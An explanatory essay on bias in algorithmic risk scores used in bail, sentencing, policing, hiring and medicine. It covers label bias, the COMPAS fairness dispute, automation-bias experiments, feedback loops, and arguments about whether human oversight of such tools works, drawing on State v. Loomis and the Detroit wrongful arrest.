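# Over-reliance on biased algorithmic risk scores, and whether some predictive tools should be banned because of it

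## Risk scores, biased predictions and automation bias

Courts, police forces, welfare agencies, hospitals and employers use predictive tools, which are software that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date, cheating on a benefit claim or falling seriously ill. The number, grade or flag the software shows is a risk score. Usually a judge, caseworker, officer, clinician or recruiter looks at the score and then decides, and lawmakers count on this person to catch the tool's mistakes. This arrangement is called human review, human oversight or "human in the loop". But if the person simply goes along with a biased score, the bias passes into the decision. Scores become biased mostly because of the data behind them. Psychologists began studying why people go along with automated systems decades ago, in aircraft cockpits.

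### A bail decision in Utah

Soon after an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the person without cash bail, set bail or keep them in jail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Triage Score* how this worked in four Utah counties where they ran a randomised trial. The judge logged into an online system and decided from the written file alone, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. The file contained the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. In randomly selected cases, it also included the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a predictive tool that dozens of US jurisdictions give to their judges.

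That output has several parts, and bias can enter at more than one of them. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the guide on the tool's website, lists nine facts used as data: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six entries about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. Race is not among them. The tool predicts three outcomes (a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence) by adding up points, with more points for facts more closely associated with the outcome. It produces two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), this step takes into account a county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, so the same scores can produce different recommendations in different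 places.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges receive the same tool's output at a first court hearing and may accept, modify or ignore its recommendation, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Utah judges often overrode the PSA. In 46.1% of the cases in which they saw it, they set cash bail when the recommendation was release without cash bail, and in 5.6% they released the defendant when the recommendation was stricter.

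The judges had some reason not to treat the score as an instruction. As Imai and colleagues point out, a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but it does not show whether bail would change that outcome.

### How a prediction comes to be biased

Two of the three outcomes the PSA predicts are arrests, because the authorities have records of arrests but not of all the crimes people commit. Arrest is therefore a proxy for crime, and if police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct, a tool built on arrests will treat the difference in policing as a difference in conduct. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, call this label bias. It also occurs in medicine, where a tool meant to find the patients with the greatest need may instead predict whose care will cost the most.

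In their central example, two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. People in heavily policed areas are arrested more often for the same number of offences, so the first person has probably offended less. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again, yet more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the tool therefore makes it better at forecasting arrests but worse at forecasting crime.

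Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ a proxy for it, X the features already in the model, and Z a feature that might be added. In general, if Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs and the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out will not increase the expected squared error on Y and will generally reduce it. Nobody can compute Cov(Y, Z | X), so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending when they tried the rule on felony arrests from a large US county.

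When arrests are used as a proxy for offending, the direction of the bias depends on the offence and the place, so it has to be checked each time. For drug and traffic offences, where police go out looking, the evidence suggests that the proxy is biased against Black defendants. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crime, using police records from 16 US states of about 3.5 million incidents, each with one offender and one victim. For murder and rape, Black and white offenders faced similar chances of arrest. For assault and robbery, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. Perhaps police put less effort into the less serious violence that Black victims suffer, or perhaps communities with a history of bad policing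 cooperate less. The data cover only crimes that police knew about, so they cannot settle how far arrests differ from offending overall.

Records can also carry bias from past decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications based on its earlier admissions files, and the program disadvantaged women and applicants with an immigrant background, just as the staff had. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes this case and applies the same reasoning to policing. If officers concentrate on one neighbourhood, they record more crime there. A tool that learns from those records then sends them back, and they record still more.

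*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) examined this loop by comparing three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. In most scenarios, treatment grew less equal over time unless a change in the pattern of crime data shifted police attention to other neighbourhoods. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate on average, but it also tended to deteriorate faster, which a single audit at launch could easily miss.

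### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over unequal errors began in May 2016. It concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial tool for rating defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed its use at sentencing that summer, in the Loomis case. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. The journalists counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending. The first row below is calculated from their counts, and the other rows are figures they reported.

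| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Low score, among those who did reoffend (false negatives) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle rows of the table that the tool was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged. Critics soon disagreed, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. In Fogliato and colleagues' summary, the critics argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of racial bias, and that the proper tests are calibration and predictive parity. Calibration means that a given score goes with the same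 rate of reoffending in every group. Predictive parity is the similar requirement that flags be right equally often in every group, which is roughly what the last row shows.

Both sides calculated correctly, but the two kinds of fairness usually cannot hold together when one group reoffends, or at least is rearrested, more often than the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 500 in the first and 400 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 500 people, 300 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who would not reoffend, or 40%. In the second it flags 400 people, 240 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who would not reoffend, or about 27%. The tool treats both groups the same, but the first has more future reoffenders, so it gets more flags,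 and therefore more false ones, among fewer people who would not reoffend.

In general, if *p* is the share who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *t* the share of reoffenders with a flag, the false-positive rate is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups, the group with the higher reoffending rate *p* must also have the higher false-positive rate. Only equal reoffending rates or a perfect predictor would remove the conflict. A county could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but a flag would then indicate a different risk depending on the defendant's race.

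Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that an error in ProPublica's data processing had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The first and last rows of the table are therefore unreliable as absolute levels. The error had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the finding that started the dispute still holds. The dispute did not address the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. Every figure in the table is based on arrests, and a tool that passes either side's test when measured by arrests can still fail it when measured by actual crime.

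### Automation bias

A decision-maker who knew all this might discount a doubtful score. Research on whether people do so began with pilots. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, an automated checklist advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and others later defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong cue although other information contradicts it.

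*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of a hundred events, and these students missed 41% of those six. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Six other times, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time.

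Blind faith is a poor explanation for this, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it was about 82% accurate when it was 94% accurate. Professionals showed a similar gap between belief and action. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning alone was not enough to act on. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84.

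Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling participants to verify every directive, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Training participants about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. In further studies using written scenarios, participants saw the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, with the reliability of each stated, and did not prefer the computer. Skitka took this to mean that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing the readings.

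Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on trust. In a 2010 review, they traced both automation bias and the related habit of complacency to an operator's excessive trust in the system. They also noted that automation bias tends to be worse when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, which raises some concern about a tool that prints a bail recommendation next to its scores.

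Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both explanations. They define weak automation bias as following the machine without looking at accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following it despite having attended to that evidence. Their example of the strong form is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases the experts dropped their own estimate for the AI's, and in 38 of those the switch made a correct assessment worse.

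A sceptic might call that reasonable deference by people who were unsure of themselves, but trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user feels. That definition seems right. However, 29 of the 67 switches improved the estimate, so counting only the other 38 as bias judges the same habit by its outcome. A trust game cited in the same paper provides cleaner evidence. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

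These findings should be applied to risk scores with care. The students had gauges they knew to be perfect, but a judge has no gauge that shows who will be rearrested. Over-reliance, in the sense of following a score that the available evidence shows or would have shown to be wrong, is therefore much harder to spot in a courtroom than in a simulator. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also report from earlier reviews that undue trust grows as the machine's output gets harder to verify, and a forecast about a stranger is very hard to verify. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count it as automation bias when an official with an impossible caseload accepts scores without checking them, because the contrary evidence was never practically within reach, but the distinction doesn't help the person who was wrongly flagged.

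Human review can also fail in ways other than deference. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person scored. A decision-maker who often overrides scores may therefore still let the biased ones through.

People who accept that human review often fails still disagree about the remedy. Some would bar a tool until its users can show that review works, while others would ban certain uses however good the review looks on paper. Still others would keep the tools and change what the human reviewer does.

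## How reliance on a score carries its bias into the decision

Decision-makers can remove some of a tool's bias by examining each case, but they remove none if they approve every score without review. Most are somewhere in between, and a short formula gives the amount of bias that remains in their decisions.

### A model of human review

Consider only people who would not do, or have not done, the thing predicted. A high-risk mark on one of them is a false flag. In a given group, let *f* be the share of these people whom the tool flags. Let *r* be the share of those flags that the decision-maker approves without examining the case, and *c* the share that the decision-maker catches when really examining one. A false flag survives if nobody examines it, which happens to a share *r*, or if somebody examines it and misses the mistake, which happens to a share (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). Adding the two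 shares and multiplying by *f* gives the group's final rate of false flags:

f(1 − c(1 − r)).

The numbers in the table below are invented. Each group contains 1,000 innocent people. The tool wrongly flags 200 people in group A and 400 in group B, and a real examination catches half of these mistakes.

| False flags that remain | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 200 | 400 | 200 |
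| Decision-maker examines every flag | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Decision-maker approves 80% of flags unexamined | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Decision-maker approves 50% of A's flags and 90% of B's unexamined | 150 | 380 | 230 |

If the decision-maker treats the groups alike, review reduces the number of mistakes, but people in group B are still twice as likely to end up with a false flag, as they were under the tool alone. In the last row, the decision-maker looks harder at group A's cases and removes 50 of its false flags but only 20 of group B's, so the final gap is wider than the tool's own. That row has slightly fewer false flags in total than the row above it (530 against 540), so an agency that counted only total errors would think its review had improved.

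Lopsided review of this kind is plausible. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants.

Attention alone is also not enough. If a real examination caught only 10% of false flags, a decision-maker who examined every case would leave 180 and 360 of them, the same as the decision-maker in the third row, who accepts most flags without examining them. For risk scores, *c* could realistically be low, because a judge has no equivalent of a pilot's gauge to check a forecast against.

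### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is people whom the tool wrongly fails to flag. In medicine they may be the main victims, since a sick patient with a low score may get no extra care. The same formula could cover them, but *r* would often be close to 1 because many offices review only the cases the tool flags. Misses can also be unequal, as in ProPublica's Broward County figures, where they favoured white defendants. A count of false flags would not show this. People seem ready to follow a machine's errors in either direction. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, varied whether a simulated diagnostic aid wrongly reported disease or wrongly ruled it out, and found no significant difference in how readily people followed it.

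Decision-makers can also add their own false flags by treating someone more harshly than the score suggests. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes pretrial hearings in which judges invoked scores selectively, to justify punitive measures. This is neither approving a score nor examining it, so *r* has no meaningful value for a judge who cites the score when it supports detention and ignores it otherwise.

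Finally, the formula compares the decision with the tool's output, not with what the same person would have decided without the tool. It also treats *c* and *r* as fixed, although using a score can change how a person decides.

### More weight on risk

A score can also change how much weight the decision-maker gives to risk. A judge deciding on pretrial release has to weigh the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail does to a family. If seeing a score makes the judge give risk more weight, people with high scores will fare worse even if the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed. Where biased data have raised one group's scores, the shift will harm that group most.

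The effect of relying on a score is hard to isolate. In an earlier experiment, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The judges may have given risk more weight, or they may have believed the tool's estimates.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found a way to tell these apart. They recruited 2,140 Americans online and gave about half of them profiles of criminal defendants and the rest profiles of applicants for a government home-improvement loan. Some participants saw a tool's risk estimate, a percentage with no recommendation, and others did not. Within each of these groups, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk of 40 people and the others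 made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Green and Chen used the average estimate for a given defendant as a proxy for the risk the deciders perceived, because asking the deciders themselves would have primed them to think about risk. If the tool only improved people's estimates, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% should have had the same chance of detention whether or not the decider had seen a score.

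Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the tool and by 2.39 with it. The tool lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. The gap between their chances of detention therefore grew by 15 points, and so did the added chance of detention for anyone whose perceived risk was 60% rather than 30% only because of bad data.

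The tool lowered the loan participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more approvals. Yet they rejected about as many applicants as people without the tool did, because they had also become more cautious. At any given level of perceived risk, their odds of rejecting an applicant were 2.09 times as high.

Green and Chen simulated the decisions twice to measure how the change in weighting affected racial disparity, once with only the tool's effect on estimates and once with its effect on weighting as well. The gap between Black and white detention rates was 5.6 percentage points in the first simulation and 7.5 in the second. Detention rates were also lower in the second simulation, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants, so someone who cares mainly about how many people are in jail could fairly call this a good result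 with unequal benefits.

The participants were laypeople with no real defendant in front of them, and judges' habits may be harder to change. The participants' failure to notice the tool's influence seems the finding most likely to apply to judges too. Those who had seen the tool gave risk more weight in their decisions, but afterwards expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. How much risk should count against liberty is a question for legislatures and courts, but here the tool changed the weight people gave to risk without anyone having decided that it should.

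### Bias that outlasts the tool

A score may also change how its users judge cases without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health. Some participants also saw advice from a supposed AI, which was correct on 50 of 60 pictures and wrong on the other ten, all with the same 40/60 mix of colours. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the advice misjudged an average of 2.21 of these ten pictures, compared with 0.69 for those who did not.

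The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, continued after the AI's advice stopped. While the advice was available, the assisted group got 35% of the 40/60 pictures wrong, compared with 6% for the unassisted group. When everyone then worked alone, the rates were 18% and 5%. The formerly assisted group's answers were also biased in the same direction as the AI's on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type on which the AI had never given advice.

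In a third experiment, with 197 people, the group that used the AI first got 37% of the 40/60 pictures wrong with it and 33% wrong afterwards without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other group worked alone first, and its error rate rose from 7% to 37% when it started using the AI, so having done the task properly beforehand did not protect them. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

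Vicente and Matute think the assisted groups had partly learned a new rule from the AI, and the way those groups leaned on the evenly mixed pictures supports this explanation. The groups may instead have been slow to start paying attention again. In either case, *c* falls. People who had never seen the AI's advice caught about 95% of the mistakes it would have made, while people who had just worked with it caught 82% in one experiment and 67% in the other. Examining a case yourself is a weaker safeguard if the tool has already influenced how you see it.

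The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect would last even a few days. A 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues suggests it might, since it reported that a group of clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. In the laboratory, warning people about AI error reduces how much of the AI's bias they adopt, but they still do worse than people without the AI.

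Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a bias could pass from people to a machine and back to people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. Fifty new participants then did the task with the network, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to an average of 56.3%, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials, and because they answered first, they could not have been copying the network's answers. A parallel chain in which people learned from other people produced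 no such rise.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias toward "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best guess if the data contain nothing else to learn from. Something similar can happen with risk scores. If a tool reports a 53% risk for everyone in a group, it has passed on only a small bias, but an office that flags everyone above 50% will flag the whole group.

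Part of the network's influence came from being labelled as an AI. When participants believed its answers came from another person, they still shifted towards answering "more sad", but by less (55.3% in the last block). In a separate experiment on estimating the movement of dots, people said a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although both had influenced them equally.

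These were mostly judgements about dots and ambiguous emotions, and did not involve social groups. One experiment came closer to hiring by asking participants which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants answered before and after looking at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Their choice of white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last. They also found that working with an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate, so people's tendency to learn from algorithms could count in favour of a good tool.

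### One tool, many decision-makers

Recruiters have different prejudices. One may mistrust applicants with foreign names while another mistrusts older applicants or no group at all, so an applicant whom one recruiter wrongly rejects has a reasonable chance elsewhere. A shared tool makes the same mistake about the same applicant each time, so recruiters who follow it make correlated errors.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a qualified applicant applies to ten employers. If each recruiter independently rejects 20% of qualified applicants by mistake, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is about one in ten million. If the recruiters instead follow one tool that wrongly flags 20% of qualified applicants, each makes as many mistakes as before, but they all reject the same people, so the applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten rises to 20%.

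Human review can break this pattern if recruiters actually examine the flags. If they examine every flag, and each catches half of the mistakes independently of the others, each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and about one applicant in 5,000 is rejected everywhere. If they instead approve 80% of flags unexamined, each wrongly rejects 18%, and 7% of applicants are rejected everywhere. An employer checking its own error rate would see it nearly double, while the number of people rejected everywhere would have risen more than 300-fold.

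Real recruiters are less independent than this, because people in one society share many stereotypes, so the contrast must be smaller in practice. Vicente and Matute's experiments still fit the basic pattern, since people using the AI made nearly all their mistakes on the one kind of picture that it got wrong. A shared mistake is also easier to find and correct than a thousand separate ones, if somebody looks for it.

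### Decisions as training data

Agencies update their tools with new records that result partly from decisions people made using the old scores. The best-known example of this feedback loop is in predictive policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how extreme the loop can become.

One model of predictive policing uses an urn containing a red ball for every past incident in one area and a black ball for every past incident in another. Each morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area can therefore gain balls only on days when the officer is there, and each ball it gains makes another visit more likely. If the two areas have equal crime, the proportion of red to black balls settles at a level that depends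 on chance and the starting numbers, so nobody can learn from the data that crime is equal. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols using figures for two areas of Oakland, California. In proportion to estimated drug crime, the busier area would have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation sent it 100%. This result is extreme because the simulation counted only crimes found on patrol, whereas residents can report crimes wherever officers happen to be. If those reports count as much as officers' discoveries and reflect crime accurately, the researchers' formula puts the busier area's share at about 60%, which is still too high but much closer to proportional. However, their simulation of the commercial program PredPol remained prone to runaway concentration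 of patrols even with many residents' reports.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the police should discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second before updating the tool. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The correction depends on the assumption that discoveries and reports track true crime, which the researchers themselves doubt.

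In this model, the officer always patrols the area that is drawn. Officers who chose some patrols independently would collect the missing records, so the strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how closely officers follow the tool.

Punishment can also raise later risk scores. In *Compounding Injustice*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Laufer (2019) examined Philadelphia court records and found evidence that incarceration increases later convictions, even after controlling for known risk factors. Past convictions and incarceration both count towards the PSA, the tool that the Utah judges used. If a high score helps send someone to prison, that person may therefore return with a higher score, which will then look correct.

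In other cases, acting on the score prevents anyone from discovering that it was wrong. A court learns whether a defendant would have reoffended only if it releases them, so a judge who detains someone because of a false flag leaves no evidence that the flag was false. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes a medical equivalent, an alert that advises doctors against ordering a blood test when the model predicts the result with high confidence. If doctors always comply, nobody runs the tests that could prove the model wrong in the cases where its confidence is highest.

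Acting on a correct score can also bias the model that replaces it. Suppose a tool flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, and doctors prevent it. The hospital's records show a patient with those symptoms who did well, so a new model trained on them will rate similar patients as safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) showed that replacing a score that has driven interventions can make predictions miscalibrated in this way. According to Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, it could help to leave out the outcomes that the first tool may have altered.

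An update that makes a model more accurate does not necessarily make it less biased. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models retrained on a mixture of human labels and labels from earlier versions of the same model, and found that accuracy and bias both increased. When a caseworker approves a model's flags without examining them, the resulting records are much like the model's own labels, but they carry the caseworker's name, so whoever trains the next version will probably mistake them for independent judgements.

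Over-reliance can also delay the discovery that a tool has become less accurate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated a hospital watching for a decline in a model's performance under different levels of trust among its doctors. Only untreated patients could show whether the model's predictions still held. When the predictions had worsened most for patients with higher scores, the alarm came much later if doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it than if they ignored the model, because treatment concealed the errors. Trust made little difference when the predictions had worsened most for patients with low scores, because trusting doctors left those patients untreated and the errors could be seen.

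## The case for barring a tool until human review is shown to work

An agency that answers worries about bias by pointing to the official who checks each score is making a factual claim that the checking works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the agency should have to support this claim with evidence before it uses the tool. Green, who also co-wrote the experiment on bail and loan decisions, argues that officials cannot do the reviewing the rules expect of them, and that the rules also do harm by making bad tools look safe and shifting blame for failures to front-line staff. The paper is about governments, but much of its argument also applies to hospitals and employers.

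### Three kinds of rule

Green collected 41 documents on human review from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk assessment in US criminal justice and child welfare. He did not sample at random, so his counts show which approaches are common among prominent policies but not how much of the world each covers.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known model is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Green thinks these rules are the weakest. They have no effect in courts and child welfare offices, where a human usually makes the final decision already. An agency that does automate a decision can avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". Twelve of the laws and bills also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision,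 but the person has to make that request after being harmed, and may not know that the right exists.

Another 14 documents, including all ten on US risk assessment, stress that officials always have discretion to depart from the score. The developer of the PSA, the bail tool used in Utah, emphasises that judges don't have to follow it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate, argued that its tool would do little unintended harm because workers were willing to use their own judgement. Green replies by citing research on automation bias and studies in which officials' overrides made things worse. He also cites police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were. But one study he cites found that staff in Allegheny County did override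 many of their tool's errors.

The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term, but Green finds three requirements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the tool, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the score. Most judges can already disagree with the tool. Experiments on helping people understand a tool have found that explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more, and that showing them a model's inner workings can make them worse at catching its mistakes. Telling people not to depend on the machine has also worked poorly, as Skitka found with the students who were told to verify every directive.

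An agency often buys a tool because it expects the tool to predict better than its staff. It then asks the same staff to notice when the tool is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green sometimes writes as if people cannot oversee algorithms, and sometimes as if nobody has shown that they can. He calls it an open question how much improved design could help, and mentions promising ideas such as asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the score. His proposal to bar a tool until human review is shown to work requires only the second claim, which is easier to defend.

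### State v. Loomis

The court case that Green examines most closely began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse County, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores on all three scales and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited them when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. The judge sentenced him to eleven years in total, six of them in confinement.

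Loomis argued on appeal that this violated due process. He said he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that the score described a group of similar offenders instead of him, and that it took his gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments but limited future use of the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports must also carry five warnings. One is that researchers have questioned in some studies whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and another is that nobody had completed a validation study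 for Wisconsin's population.

The trial judge had not seen those five warnings, but the justices upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without the score.

Green finds a contradiction in the court's reasoning. The justices welcomed risk assessment because better information should help judges reach better sentences, yet they approved its use in this case on the ground that it had not changed the sentence. A tool cannot improve sentences without changing some of them. There is no reason to have a score that may only confirm what the judge would have decided anyway. But if the score may change the decision, all the court's doubts about accuracy and due process apply, and the judge's discretion is the only safeguard.

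The court has a partial defence. Its opinion allows judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the terms of supervision, and a score could well make a difference in those decisions. "Not determinative" might also mean only that the score cannot settle the matter alone, which would let it tip a close case. But the court applied a stricter test to Loomis's sentence, which was whether it would have been the same without the score. A score that tips a close case would fail that test, and close cases are where a score would be most useful. A narrower objection therefore remains, which is that the ruling doesn't specify how much influence a score may have. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, and she quoted a dictionary to distinguish the two words.

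Another problem is that the court took the judge's word for what the sentence would have been without COMPAS. The judge may have been right, and Loomis's lawyer said he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not notice that a score had changed how they decided, so an honest judge could easily be mistaken about its effect.

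Justice Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Over her dissent, they had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief. The vendor's announcement of the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is nevertheless headlined "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it does quote the condition "if used properly". The justices had serious doubts about the tool and added a human safeguard that they had not tested, yet their ruling gave the vendor something to advertise. Green worries about this kind of legitimising effect.

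### The Detroit arrest

Green's second complaint is about who takes the blame when human review fails. His example is the arrest of Robert Williams, which involved facial recognition. This software ranks photographs by resemblance and does not predict behaviour, but the division of labour is similar, since the software picks out a person and an official is supposed to check.

In 2018 a man stole $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in Detroit. According to CBS News (2021), the state police ran an image from the shop's camera against a database of nearly 50 million faces. An old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams came up ninth among 243 possible matches, and an analyst sent it to Detroit as an investigative lead only. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed on Williams's behalf, gives his account of what happened next. A detective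 showed six photos to a security consultant who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same grainy video. Police had already told her that their lead came from facial recognition, and she picked Williams. The detective then obtained a warrant without mentioning that the software had failed to match Williams's current licence photo. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

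James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from the post. Green recounts that representatives of all three companies behind the software also blamed the investigators.

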